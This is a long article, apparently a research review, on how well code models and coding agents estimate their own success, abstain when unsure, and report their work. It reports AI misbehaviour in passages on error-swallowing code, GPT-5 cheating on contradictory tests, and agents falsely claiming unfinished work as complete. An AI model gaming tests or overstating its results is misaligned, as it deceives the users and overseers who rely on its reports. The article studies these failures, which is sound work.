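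Better calibration therefore does not always improve a tool's decisions. *Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) reports the same problem in a simpler setting, where models classify existing code as faulty or vulnerable. Standard calibration methods often improved calibration measures without consistently improving decisions about which answers to accept.

### An earlier study found higher scores

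The 2024 study by Spiess and colleagues is somewhat more encouraging. It tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2 on writing functions, completing single lines in real Python projects and repairing one-line bugs. The uncorrected scores were poor. Only 52% of line completions with an average token probability above 90% passed their tests. But GPT-3.5's best score reached an AUC of 0.77 on HumanEval and a skill of 0.15 after Platt scaling, well above anything in the 2026 study.

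Much of this conflict disappears when the two studies are compared on the same kind of score. The 0.77 came from *total* probability, which multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens together. GPT-3.5's *average* token probability had an AUC of only 0.61 on the same programs. The 2026 study's sequence probability appears to be adjusted for length, as perplexity is, because the two have identical AUCs. The 2026 comparison may therefore leave out the strongest simple score from 2024.

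Total probability's advantage may come largely from program length rather than the model's uncertainty. Each extra token lowers it, so long programs receive low scores, and they may also fail more often because their tasks are harder. Length alone had an AUC of 0.64 for GPT-3.5 on HumanEval.

The models and tests also differ. The extra tests in HumanEval+ catch some programs that pass HumanEval, and those near misses may be the hardest failures to detect. Even within the 2024 study, total probability on HumanEval had an AUC of 0.70 for Codex but 0.44 for CodeGen2, which is worse than chance.

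Spiess and colleagues also asked each model to assess its own code. When GPT-3.5 answered "true" or "false", and the researchers used the probability of "true" as the score, the AUC was 0.73 on HumanEval. When it wrote a percentage instead, the AUC was 0.54. For line completion, even the true-or-false score was close to chance.

Showing GPT-3.5 five earlier completions, marked as correct or incorrect, raised the skill score of its confidence for line completion from 0 to 0.15 after scaling. The examples had to resemble the current code, and five chosen at random didn't help. To use this method, a developer needs a store of past completions with known results, and building one takes much more work than reading probabilities the model has already calculated.

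A calibration curve may also stop working when the task changes. Curves fitted on HumanEval worked almost as well on MBPP and vice versa, with average skill falling only from 0.14 to 0.12. But when the researchers fitted a curve to line completions and applied it to whole functions, average skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28. Ignoring the scores and assuming the average success rate would have been far more accurate.

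### Doubtful lines and code repairs

A score for a whole program doesn't show the user which lines to check. Gros and Devanbu instead estimated the chance that each line would need editing. They took programs by GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder that failed their tests, and asked stronger models for the smallest change that would make each program pass. If no model succeeded, they used a reference solution where they could. They counted the changed lines as wrong, and in one example the only fault was a `>=`.

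A *probe*, a small additional layer that reads a language model's internal state as the model processes code, learned from these labelled programs to predict which lines would change. It reached a skill of about 0.2, and it also worked on code written by a much larger model than the one it was reading.

That is far higher than the 0.041 for whole programs in the 2026 study, but the comparison is loose because Platt scaling adjusts only two numbers, whereas a probe can learn from many features of the code. The final data also leave out 407 of the 953 problems GPT-4o failed, because the researchers had no usable patch for them. Those programs were probably among the more seriously broken, so the skill was measured mostly on failures that someone could repair. A program might also take the wrong approach overall without containing any doubtful lines.

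Code repair gives another reason to look at individual tokens, because a model fixing a bug copies most of the original code and makes only a few real decisions. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five confidence scores on 14 open models that repaired bugs, fixed vulnerabilities or acted on code-review comments. The probability of the least likely token, the simplest of the new scores, performed best.

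Fitting separate Platt curves to groups of similar tasks improved calibration further, especially for review comments. Counting how many of ten confidence bands the calibrated scores covered served as a check for scores bunching into a few bands. Spiess and colleagues had found little or no skill in confidence scores for code repair, so the improvement looks like progress.

However, Lin and colleagues counted a revision as correct if it matched the developer's version exactly, moved the code closer to that version, or satisfied a tool that checks code without running it. They didn't run tests. Token probability measures how predictable the text is, so exact matching is a particularly favourable test for it. When Spiess and colleagues judged the same line completions by exact match and by running tests, GPT-3.5's total probability had a skill of 0.38 at predicting an exact match, but only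 0.07 at predicting whether the tests would pass. The least-likely-token score may be just as useful for predicting test results, but confirming that needs a separate experiment.

### Confidence about security

A program can work and still be insecure, so a user might want a separate warning about security. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next write 36,000 programs for 100 tasks prone to security flaws. The models then estimated how likely each program was to work and to be secure. Separate tests, including attempts to exploit the code, checked both properties.

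Every model's estimates were better calibrated for security than for whether the code worked. Gemini's ECE was 0.16–0.17 for security and 0.42–0.44 for whether the code worked. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that models judge security more reliably, but better calibration doesn't make the security estimates useful. Only about 16–17% of Gemini's programs were secure, so always answering with that rate would give a Brier score of about 0.14. Gemini's own security estimates scored 0.19–0.20, a Brier skill score of roughly −0.4. Its estimates of whether the code worked had a Brier score of 0.42–0.44. That is also worse than always answering with the share of programs that worked, p, which would score p(1 − p), at most 0.25.

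Part of the overconfidence may come from a mismatch between the prompt and the scoring. The prompt told the model to assume that its code passed the functional tests, but the scoring counted every program that failed those tests as insecure, so a model could answer the question correctly and still appear overconfident. The paper also reports two sets of results for what seems to be the same measurement. Gemini's security ECE is about 0.25 in one and 0.16 in the other, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

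One method had an ECE of almost zero. For each task, it took the share of the model's 20 programs that passed the security tests and used that share as the confidence score for all 20. The score matches the success rate by construction, but it can't separate passing programs from failing ones within a task. It also requires the test results that a confidence score is supposed to predict.

The models' confidence estimates were much worse on 125 tasks that involved patching a known vulnerability in a real software project. GPT-4o-mini's ECE rose from 0.41 to 0.70, and the share of its programs that were insecure despite a confidence of at least 0.8 rose from 17% to 83%. The size of the project may not be the only cause, since patching an existing flaw is a different job from writing a new function.

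## Telling a model to abstain when it is unsure

With a confidence score, someone else must decide which programs to accept. Another approach is to prompt the model to make that decision itself and write code only when it is likely to succeed. Rathnasuriya and Yang tried this on the same four small open models. They told each model to answer only if it was more than 95% confident and otherwise to output "I don't know". They also told it that mistakes carried a high penalty and that "I don't know" carried none.

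In their example, an MBPP exercise, the task is to write a function that checks whether a number is the difference of two squares. OpenCoder wrote a function that checks for a sum of two squares. The number 3 is a difference (4 − 1) but not a sum, and 2 is a sum (1 + 1) but not a difference. The number 5 is both, so a test that used only 5 would miss the error. A correct function needs only one line, because a whole number is a difference of two squares unless dividing it by 4 leaves a remainder of 2.

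Rathnasuriya and Yang write that they saw "the same qualitative pattern" in all the models, but they don't report how often any of them abstained. Without those rates, the example proves little, because a model that followed the instruction perfectly could still fail on up to one in twenty of the tasks it answered, and this exercise could be one of them. A proper test would measure how often the model abstains and how often it succeeds when it answers. OpenCoder fails 109 of the 378 tasks in MBPP+ under an ordinary prompt. The instruction clearly wouldn't have worked if OpenCoder had answered every task under the new prompt and failed just as many, but it would have worked quite well if the model had abstained on most of those 109, even with the failure in the example.

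### Why 95% confidence means a penalty of 19

Suppose a correct program earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong program costs L points. If a program has a probability p of being correct, the expected score for submitting it is

p − (1 − p) × L.

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold t, set L = t / (1 − t). The expected score is then positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t.

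| Answer only if more likely to be correct than | Penalty for an error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |

The idea of rejecting doubtful cases according to the cost of an error is decades old. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proposed stating the confidence threshold and the penalty for errors in the prompt, so that the model has the information it needs to decide whether to answer. (They mistakenly give the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2 instead of 3.) An equivalent rule awards one point for a correct answer, t points for abstaining and nothing for an error, where t is the threshold. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns t, so the break-even point is still p = t.

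At a penalty of 19, the best policy for OpenCoder might have been to abstain on everything. It passes 71.2% of MBPP+, so answering every task would score 0.712 − 0.288 × 19, or about −4.8 points per task. To score above zero, it would have to answer only a group of tasks where more than 95% of its programs work. Its token confidence can't identify such a group, since its most confident programs passed no more often than average. A threshold of 50% would be a fairer test of whether the model can adjust, because answering everything would score about 0.42 and abstaining on the right tasks would raise that.

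The rule also does not account for hedged compliance, in which a model supplies a program with a warning, as some models did on impossible requests. It scores such a program as right or wrong by its tests, regardless of the warning.

### Database queries with a penalty for errors

Rates are available for one kind of code generation, *text-to-SQL*, in which a model turns a question in ordinary English into a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving information from databases. Many people who ask such questions can't read the query, so they are unlikely to notice a mistake.

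*TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark in which half of the test questions have no correct query. For a database about orchestras, one such question asks which orchestra has the most members, although the database doesn't record membership. Another asks which factors most influence attendance, which requires statistical analysis that SQL doesn't offer. A model earns 1 point for a correct query or for abstaining on an unanswerable question, and 0 for abstaining on an answerable one. It loses c points for a wrong query or for any query written for an unanswerable question.

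The table shows average scores, as percentages, for questions about airline flights. The last column can be calculated from the other two, because raising the penalty from 0 to 10 takes away ten points for every error.

| Method | Penalty 0 | Penalty 10 | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain on everything | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0% |
| One prompted model writes queries and decides when to abstain | 73.4 | −190.2 | 26.4% |
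| A prompted detector removes unanswerable questions first | 88.9 | −2.5 | 9.1% |
| The same, with a further check on each query | 54.5 | 51.4 | 0.3% |

The single prompted model is the closest match to telling a model to say "I don't know", and it made errors on about a quarter of the questions. Its score without a penalty and its error rate add up to almost 100%, so it almost never abstained on a question that had an answer. The most cautious method made very few errors but also answered very few questions, and it scored only 1.4 points higher than abstaining on every question would.

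Lee and colleagues tested 14 methods on four collections of questions, which gives 56 results. With a penalty of 10, only two of the 56 were better than abstaining on every question. One of the two was on Spider, which covers many different databases. The method scored 50.1 there at every penalty, so it must have made no errors and answered roughly one question.

*Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (2024) describes a competition that used the same scoring rule for questions about hospital records. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to agents that can run a query, look at the result and try again before they answer or abstain. Of the 2,101 test questions, 60 were unanswerable, so an agent that abstained on every question would score 0.03.

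GPT-4o, the strongest of the five models tested, answered 84% of the questions and was wrong on 46% of those. Per 100 questions, that is about 45 correct answers, 39 wrong ones and 2 correct refusals. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, the score is about (45 + 2 − 39) / 100 = 0.08. With a penalty of 9, it is about (45 + 2 − 9 × 39) / 100 = −3.04, close to the −3.02 that Song and colleagues report and far worse than the score for refusing every question.

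GPT-4o also answered a third of the unanswerable questions. It took an average of 3.35 steps when it made up an answer and 2.12 when it correctly refused. An agent that can look at the data may therefore still fail to recognise that the data it needs is missing.

These figures have some weaknesses. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a smaller version of it, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether answers that weren't identical to the reference still matched it. The scores at both penalties also come from the same answers, so GPT-4o doesn't seem to have become more cautious when the penalty for errors was higher. Nothing in the described setup suggests that it was told the penalty.

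Song and colleagues added a separate system that stopped the agent or withheld doubtful answers. With a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-4o's score from 0.08 to 0.24. With penalties of 4 and 9, it withheld almost everything and the score was close to 0.03. Under this scoring rule, abstaining earns a point if the question turns out to be unanswerable, so the exact threshold for answering is slightly higher than c / (1 + c). If the chance that the question is unanswerable is e, the model should answer only when its answer has a probability of at least (c + e) / (1 + c) of being correct.

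### Larger models that know the penalty

Factual questions provide better evidence on whether larger models respond to a stated penalty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. The prompt contained only the question in one condition, and in another it also gave the number of points for abstaining, which is equivalent to stating a penalty for errors. The table shows average scores with a penalty of 1.

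| | Scoring not explained | Scoring explained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models scored higher when the prompt explained the scoring, and they abstained more often as the threshold rose. But they didn't abstain often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by never answering.

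Large models can evidently follow an abstention prompt to some degree, though the OpenCoder example alone might suggest otherwise. The result may not apply to code, since noticing an unfamiliar date differs from noticing an error in a program. The closest evidence on code comes from *ImpossibleBench*, where GPT-5 cheated much less often on contradictory tests when it could stop and ask for human help. However, an agent that can run contradictory tests sees them fail, while a model that writes and submits a single program gets no such clue.

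Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts also differ from ordinary requests, because users rarely state how confident a model should be. A programmer who asks for a function expects the model to judge when a warning is worthwhile.

At least one developer, OpenAI, has written rules for that judgement in its Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Kalai and colleagues, two of whom work at OpenAI, summarise the ranking in the December 2025 version as "correct answer > no answer > wrong answer" and call it vague. The ranking doesn't specify how much better each outcome is than the next. Any penalty above zero for a wrong answer fits it, so it is as compatible with answering at 5% confidence as with abstaining at 94%. OpenAI's blog post about the 2025 work, *Why language models hallucinate*, states that models "can abstain when uncertain",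 but they often don't, and researchers have proposed several reasons why.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Most coding benchmarks give a point for a program that passes the tests and nothing for anything else. This is the rule above with t = 0. Abstaining earns 0 and answering earns p, so abstaining scores lower whenever there is any chance of success. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know".

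Ranking models by accuracy can favour the less reliable one. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but it would rank below o4-mini because its accuracy is slightly lower.

The 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues shows how the same problem would lead a developer who looked only at accuracy to reject a simple way to reduce errors. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This lowered the accuracy of all four models when the prompt didn't explain the scoring, for example from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5. With a penalty of 1, the same method raised every model's score, and GPT-5's went from 0.05 to 0.28.

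The arithmetic behind the incentive to guess is clear, but it is harder to tell whether that incentive explains why today's models guess, because companies don't publish enough about how they train and select models. A developer could advertise its SWE-bench scores and still penalise confident errors during training.

Some training experiments support the explanation. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give responses that earn a reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several rewards. In one set of results, the original model got 9% of its answers right, with an average confidence of about 60%. After training that rewarded only correct answers, it got 17% right, but its average confidence rose to about 98%. The AUC of its confidence fell from 0.77 to 0.44, so its confidence, which had been fairly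 useful for ranking its answers, no longer was.

Rewarding calibration alone was no better. Under two such rewards, accuracy fell to zero and confidence fell almost to zero, so the model was nearly perfectly calibrated even though its answers were always wrong. Most of the other rewards avoided both extremes, with an accuracy of 17–22% and an expected calibration error below 0.16. The paper's training data includes HotpotQA, a collection of factual questions, so the same rewards might have different effects on code. Still, the results are direct evidence that rewarding correctness alone can make a model both more accurate and more overconfident.

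Grading can't explain every error, because models make errors before anyone grades them. Kalai and colleagues analyse a *base model*, which has only learned to predict the next token in its training data. They consider using the model to classify an equal mix of true statements and random errors, accepting each statement whose probability is above a cut-off. They prove that the model's error rate when generating statements is at least roughly twice its error rate as a classifier, provided that the model is calibrated and false statements greatly outnumber true ones.

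Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are especially hard. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The same reasoning applies to package names such as dotenv-vault-lite. The proof doesn't cover models that have been trained further, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could avoid all such errors by saying "I don't know".

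### What instruction tuning changes

Developers turn a base model into an assistant partly through *instruction tuning*, which trains it on requests paired with suitable responses. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of two models on MBPP+.

Instruction tuning raised both models' confidence in their failing programs. In OpenCoder's failing programs, average token confidence rose from 0.87 to 0.92 and average entropy fell from 0.48 to 0.24. Both measures changed by similar amounts in its passing programs, so confidence didn't clearly get better or worse at ranking passing programs above failing ones. The AUC of its confidence went from 0.523 to 0.509, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.09 to 0.07 for the change.

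DeepSeek-Coder's ranking did improve. Its base version tended to assign higher confidence to failing programs than to passing ones, with an AUC of 0.439. After tuning, the AUC was 0.565, and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.04 to 0.21. The tuned model tends to assign higher confidence to passing programs, though its ranking is still weak.

The increase in certainty may have little to do with correctness. A tuned model tends to write in a more uniform style, which makes each token easier to predict in both correct and incorrect programs. The tuned and untuned models also fail on different tasks, so the comparison is between different sets of programs.

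In this experiment, tuning raised the two models' token confidence in failing code. The experiment doesn't show that tuning also made them less likely to abstain, because Rathnasuriya and Yang don't report giving the "I don't know" prompt to the base versions. Tuning could plausibly have that effect if the examples nearly always contain code, since a model would have little opportunity to learn when to decline. Testing this would require tuning the same base model on sets with different numbers of abstentions.

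### Signs of error inside the model

A model might also fail to abstain because it doesn't use information it has already computed. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called a *hidden state*. Hidden states contain much more information than the final token probabilities.

Rathnasuriya and Yang measured the *effective rank* of the hidden states for programs that CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote for HumanEval+. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which the hidden states vary. It was higher for failing programs than for passing ones in many of the middle and later layers.

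Program length could explain at least part of this. Harder tasks often need longer programs, which have more tokens and therefore more hidden states, leaving more room for variation. Rathnasuriya and Yang don't describe any correction for length, and they call the analysis exploratory. They also give no AUC for effective rank, so it's unclear whether this measure would detect failures better than the token scores.

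Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, used a design that deals with task difficulty more convincingly. They took pairs of programs for the same task, one correct and one incorrect, and gave each program to the model along with the task description. Then they

1. recorded the hidden state at the last token in every layer,
2. subtracted one program's hidden state from the other's and centred the differences on their average,
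3. found the direction along which these differences varied most in each layer,
4. used the known labels to decide which end of that direction meant "correct", and
5. kept the layer that best separated correct from incorrect programs in a separate set of tasks.

A new program's score is its position along the chosen direction. Because both programs in a pair solve the same task, the direction can't simply reflect which tasks are hard.

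In one task, the program must sum the odd numbers at even positions in a list. An incorrect program sums the odd numbers at odd positions instead. CodeLlama 7B assigned this program a higher probability than the correct one, and its stated confidence didn't rank the correct program first either. Across four models, scores from hidden states identified correct programs better than probabilities or stated confidence did.

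The hidden-state scores can also be used to choose between several programs for one task without running them. On HumanEval, this raised the success rate by an average of 21.3% relative to the model's direct answer, compared with 17.7% for the best existing method. The gain on BigCodeBench was 51.1%, but choosing a program at random gave 32.5%. Most of the improvement on BigCodeBench therefore came from sampling new programs, and using the scores raised the success rate roughly 14% above that of random choice.

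This is fairly good evidence that hidden states contain information about correctness that is missing from the output, but it is weaker evidence about abstaining. A score that picks the better of two programs doesn't show whether that program works, which is what an abstention rule has to be based on. The researchers also needed labelled pairs of programs to find the direction, so their result doesn't show that the model could use the signal to decide when to write "I don't know".

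### Code that hides its own failures

Even when a model gives no warning, a faulty program may provide one by crashing. Programmers complain that models often write code that prevents the crash. The following function is meant to look up how many units of an item are in a warehouse.

```
def stock_level(item):
    try:
        return warehouse.count(item)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

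If the connection to the warehouse database fails, the function returns 0, which is also the correct answer for an item that is out of stock. Software that reorders items at zero would then buy things the warehouse already has. Without the `try` and `except` lines, the program would stop with an error message and somebody would investigate.

A popular explanation is reinforcement learning. If training rewards programs for passing tests, and a crash always fails a test, a model may learn to catch every error and return a harmless-looking value. A test that checks only whether `stock_level` returns a number would pass even if the function misspelled the name of the database, as long as it caught the error and returned a number anyway.

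This explanation is a conjecture. Very few of the failing programs in Turbulence crashed, which fits the conjecture but also fits the simpler explanation that models rarely write code that crashes on small exercises. Human programmers also write functions like this one, so models may have copied the habit from their training data. The habit is sometimes correct, for instance when a web page shows a blank picture because a user's photo won't load.

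An experiment could separate these explanations by training two copies of one model on the same tasks. One copy's tests would check only normal operation, while the other's would also cut the database connection and require the program to report an error. If the first copy wrote many more functions like `stock_level`, the reward would be the likely cause. A user can already tell a model to let errors reach the rest of the program, and can check whether it has complied by disconnecting the database and running the code.

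## Coding agents' forecasts of their own success

Before handing a bug to a coding agent, a programmer could ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. An agent can read the project's files, so its answer can draw on more than the token probabilities of one program. If the answer were reliable, the programmer could give the agent only the bugs it was likely to fix.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested coding agents' forecasts on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix involves 107 lines of code in about four files. The agents ran on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. For each task, one agent attempted the fix, and a second agent running the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success from 0 to 100. The second agent could read and search the files but couldn't run or change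 any code, so it couldn't try out a fix or see test results.

### Before, during and after the work

The forecaster answered at different moments, and each could help with a different decision.

Before the work began, the agent saw only the task description and the project. Its prompt included the instruction "Explore the repository to understand the issue, then estimate P(success)". This forecast could help a programmer decide whether to give the agent the task, but it can only reflect how hard the task looks.

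When the other agent had completed 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps, the forecaster read what it had done so far. The prompt suggested checking whether the approach was sound, whether the agent had found the root cause, and whether it showed signs of confusion. A falling forecast could justify stopping a run early.

Once the patch was finished, the forecaster saw it and estimated the chance that it was correct. This estimate could be used to decide whether a person needs to review the patch. Only at this stage could the forecaster catch mistakes in the final patch. In a second version, the prompt began "Your job is to find problems" and included an instruction to look for bugs before giving the estimate.

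The table shows the average forecasts, with the AUC in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| After 50% | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| After 75% | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
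| After, ordinary review | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

Of the 18 average forecasts, 17 were too high. The forecasts made before or after the work all had worse Brier scores than always predicting the overall success rate of 27%, which would have scored about 0.20 (0.27 × 0.73). The best score among them was 0.26, for the forecasts Claude made after looking for bugs.

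Broken tasks may explain some of the gap, since OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. But even if 30 of these 100 tasks were impossible to pass, Claude would have solved 27 of the other 70, or 39%, still far below the 61% it forecast in ordinary review. Broken tasks would also lower the AUC, because a forecaster can't see that a hidden test is faulty.

Seeing the finished patch didn't make ordinary forecasts better at separating successes from failures. For all three models, the AUC was slightly lower than before the work. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, none of these differences is statistically significant. Claude's AUC of 0.64 before the work, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.78.

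Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch leads the forecaster to give too little weight to the difficulty of the task. One task involved a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success and warned that the agent might lack the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software underneath. After reading the patch, it gave 82% because the "logic seems sound", but the patch failed.

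The agents' forecasts fell during the work by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Claude's fell by 46 percentage points on successes and 38 on failures, so a rule that stopped its runs when the forecast dropped would have been at least as likely to stop a successful run as a failing one. Being asked about signs of confusion may have caused some of the drop.

### The cost of accepting everything above 70%

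Suppose a company lets an agent take any task it gives itself more than a 70% chance of completing. Under the penalty rule for abstaining, this cut-off makes sense if a failure loses 2⅓ times (0.7 / 0.3) as much as a success gains. For instance, a working fix might save an hour, while a faulty one wastes 2 hours and 20 minutes because somebody has to trace the fault and undo the change.

The agent rates each of 100 tasks at 80%, so it accepts them all. The company expects 80 successes and 20 failures:

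80 × 1 − 20 × 2⅓ ≈ 33 hours saved.

But the agent's true success rate is 30%, so the company gets 30 successes and 70 failures:

30 × 1 − 70 × 2⅓ ≈ −133 hours.

The rule could still lose the company time even if the agent's forecasts tended to be higher for tasks it could solve. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, 62% of forecasts for failing tasks were 70% or higher. Suppose the agent accepted that share of its 70 failing tasks, about 43, along with all 30 tasks it could solve. The 30 successes would offset only 12 failures, so the company would lose about 70 hours.

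### Agents that can see their own failures

An agent might make better forecasts if it knew how often it had failed before. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* by offering models nine contracts in sequence, each for one BigCodeBench task. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. The prompt included earlier contracts and their results, along with an instruction to treat any accepted contract that failed as a sign of overconfidence.

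Every original model had solved the same half of the tasks in the collection and failed the other half. A model that accepted every contract would therefore break even on average, while one that forecast perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract.

GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and earned about nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose, although its AUC didn't improve. Declining contracts at random wouldn't have raised profits, because the average contract was worth nothing. So Sonnet's forecasts must already have ranked the tasks to some degree, and a stricter cut-off let it use that ranking.

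All the models were still somewhat overconfident, forecasting success rates above 50% after failing about half the tasks they had accepted. But their decisions were consistent with their forecasts. Each model mostly accepted contracts when its forecast of success was above some threshold and declined them when it was below. Forecasts that are too high could also explain why models given an explicit penalty for errors still answer too many questions.

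Contracts on unrelated tasks may teach a model its overall success rate without teaching it which tasks are hard. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) instead tests a method that retrieves past experience for each new case. On SWE-bench Verified, four models had AUCs between 0.775 and 0.846 with this method, compared with 0.698 to 0.826 when they simply stated their confidence after writing a patch.

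Even the lower range is well above the AUCs on SWE-bench Pro. But the tasks and models differed between the two benchmarks, and ranking is easier when tasks vary more in difficulty, so the higher figures don't show that confidence stated after the work is generally reliable.

### Looking for bugs and thinking for longer

Telling the forecaster to look for bugs improved calibration by lowering its forecasts, which had been too high. The prompt had to lower forecasts more for failing patches than for working ones to improve discrimination as well.

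GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell about as much on working patches (11 percentage points) as on failing ones (12). Claude's fell by 16 points on failing patches and 8 on working ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. The differences for Claude and Gemini look promising, but neither is statistically significant.

One patch for the website Open Library was supposed to make a new book identifier appear in search results. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success because it added the identifier to the list of fields that the site fetches. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25% because a later function would still leave the identifier out of the results. The patch failed. Reviewing for bugs cost $0.52 per patch on average, compared with $0.23 for ordinary review.

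Bias toward their own work doesn't seem to explain the models' overconfidence. In a comparison on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches higher than Gemini's, with averages of 74% and 51%, but Gemini also rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches higher than its own, with averages of 91% and 72%.

More reasoning didn't clearly help either. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave agents 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the agent doing the work had to "estimate the likelihood that you will successfully implement the resolution to the issue". It gave a final estimate after submitting its patch.

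The reasoning models forecast no better than the others, and some did worse. The cleanest comparison is between two settings of GPT-5.1. Its final estimates separated successes from failures significantly better than its first ones when reasoning was off, but not when it was set to medium. Reasoning doesn't always prevent this improvement, since o1, an older reasoning model, also improved significantly during the work.

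All the Claude Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment became more confident as they worked, whereas Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts of success fell sharply in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. This could be because Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues questioned an observer reading a record of it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it rather than criticise it. Researchers could test this explanation by asking both the working agent and an observer about the same runs, using the same prompt.

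### A hard task or a weak agent?

A single run can't show whether a particular forecast was wrong, since an agent with a true 70% chance of success still fails three times in ten. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) therefore had each agent attempt every task 32 times. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which agents type commands into a terminal, and from TBLite, an easier collection. Agents made their forecasts from the task description alone.

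A coding agent's forecast can fail to reflect the agent's own ability. On the Terminal-Bench task token-auth-websocket, GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, forecast an 88% chance of success and solved the task in 26 of 32 attempts (81%). Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, also forecast 88% but failed every time. Both forecasts might reasonably describe how hard the task looks to a strong agent, but only GLM-5.2's was useful to the person relying on it.

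On TBLite, GLM-5.2 forecast an average success rate of about 86% and achieved 73%, while Qwen3.5-9B forecast about 80% and achieved 42%. The overestimates were 13 and 38 percentage points, respectively. GLM-5.2 was less overconfident mainly because it solved more tasks, as its average forecast was slightly higher than Qwen3.5-9B's. A newer model can therefore appear less overconfident just because it succeeds more often.

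Reviewing its finished work didn't always make the small model more realistic. Before attempting a task called mlflow-register, it forecast an 18% chance of success. It solved the task in one of 32 attempts, but when it judged those attempts afterward, it rated 31 of them as successful.

A predictor separate from the agent may be a better guide to which tasks the agent is likely to fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites one that makes its prediction before the agent starts, using only fixed properties of the task, and reaches an AUC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified. Like the prompt-only confidence scores, it can't distinguish a good patch from a bad one for the same task.

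### Reports that claim too much

Programmers rarely ask an agent for its percentage chance of success. They usually rely on the message it writes when it stops, which may describe unfinished work as finished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts unfaithful claims by type and finds that 235 of them, or 69.3%, overstated what the work had achieved. That percentage is a share of the claims collected, not the rate at which agents' reports are wrong.

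In one case, an agent had to make sure that database tables had the same indexes whether they were new, rebuilt or recovered. Two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But for tables whose keys already combined several columns, its code stopped before checking the indexes, and the tests didn't cover such tables. The agent had real evidence for only part of the work it reported as complete.

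A second model may fail to detect an agent's false claim of success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that claimed success when the state of the software showed failure. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, 75.8% of coding-agent runs that ended with an explicit claim about their status falsely claimed success. Models acting as judges had an AUC of only 0.54 at detecting these false claims. A simple detector based on word frequencies reached 0.95 on tasks it hadn't seen, so the records of failed runs contain clues that the judges missed. However, the detector has to be trained on runs with known outcomes in the same setting.

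### Developers' tests of impossible tasks

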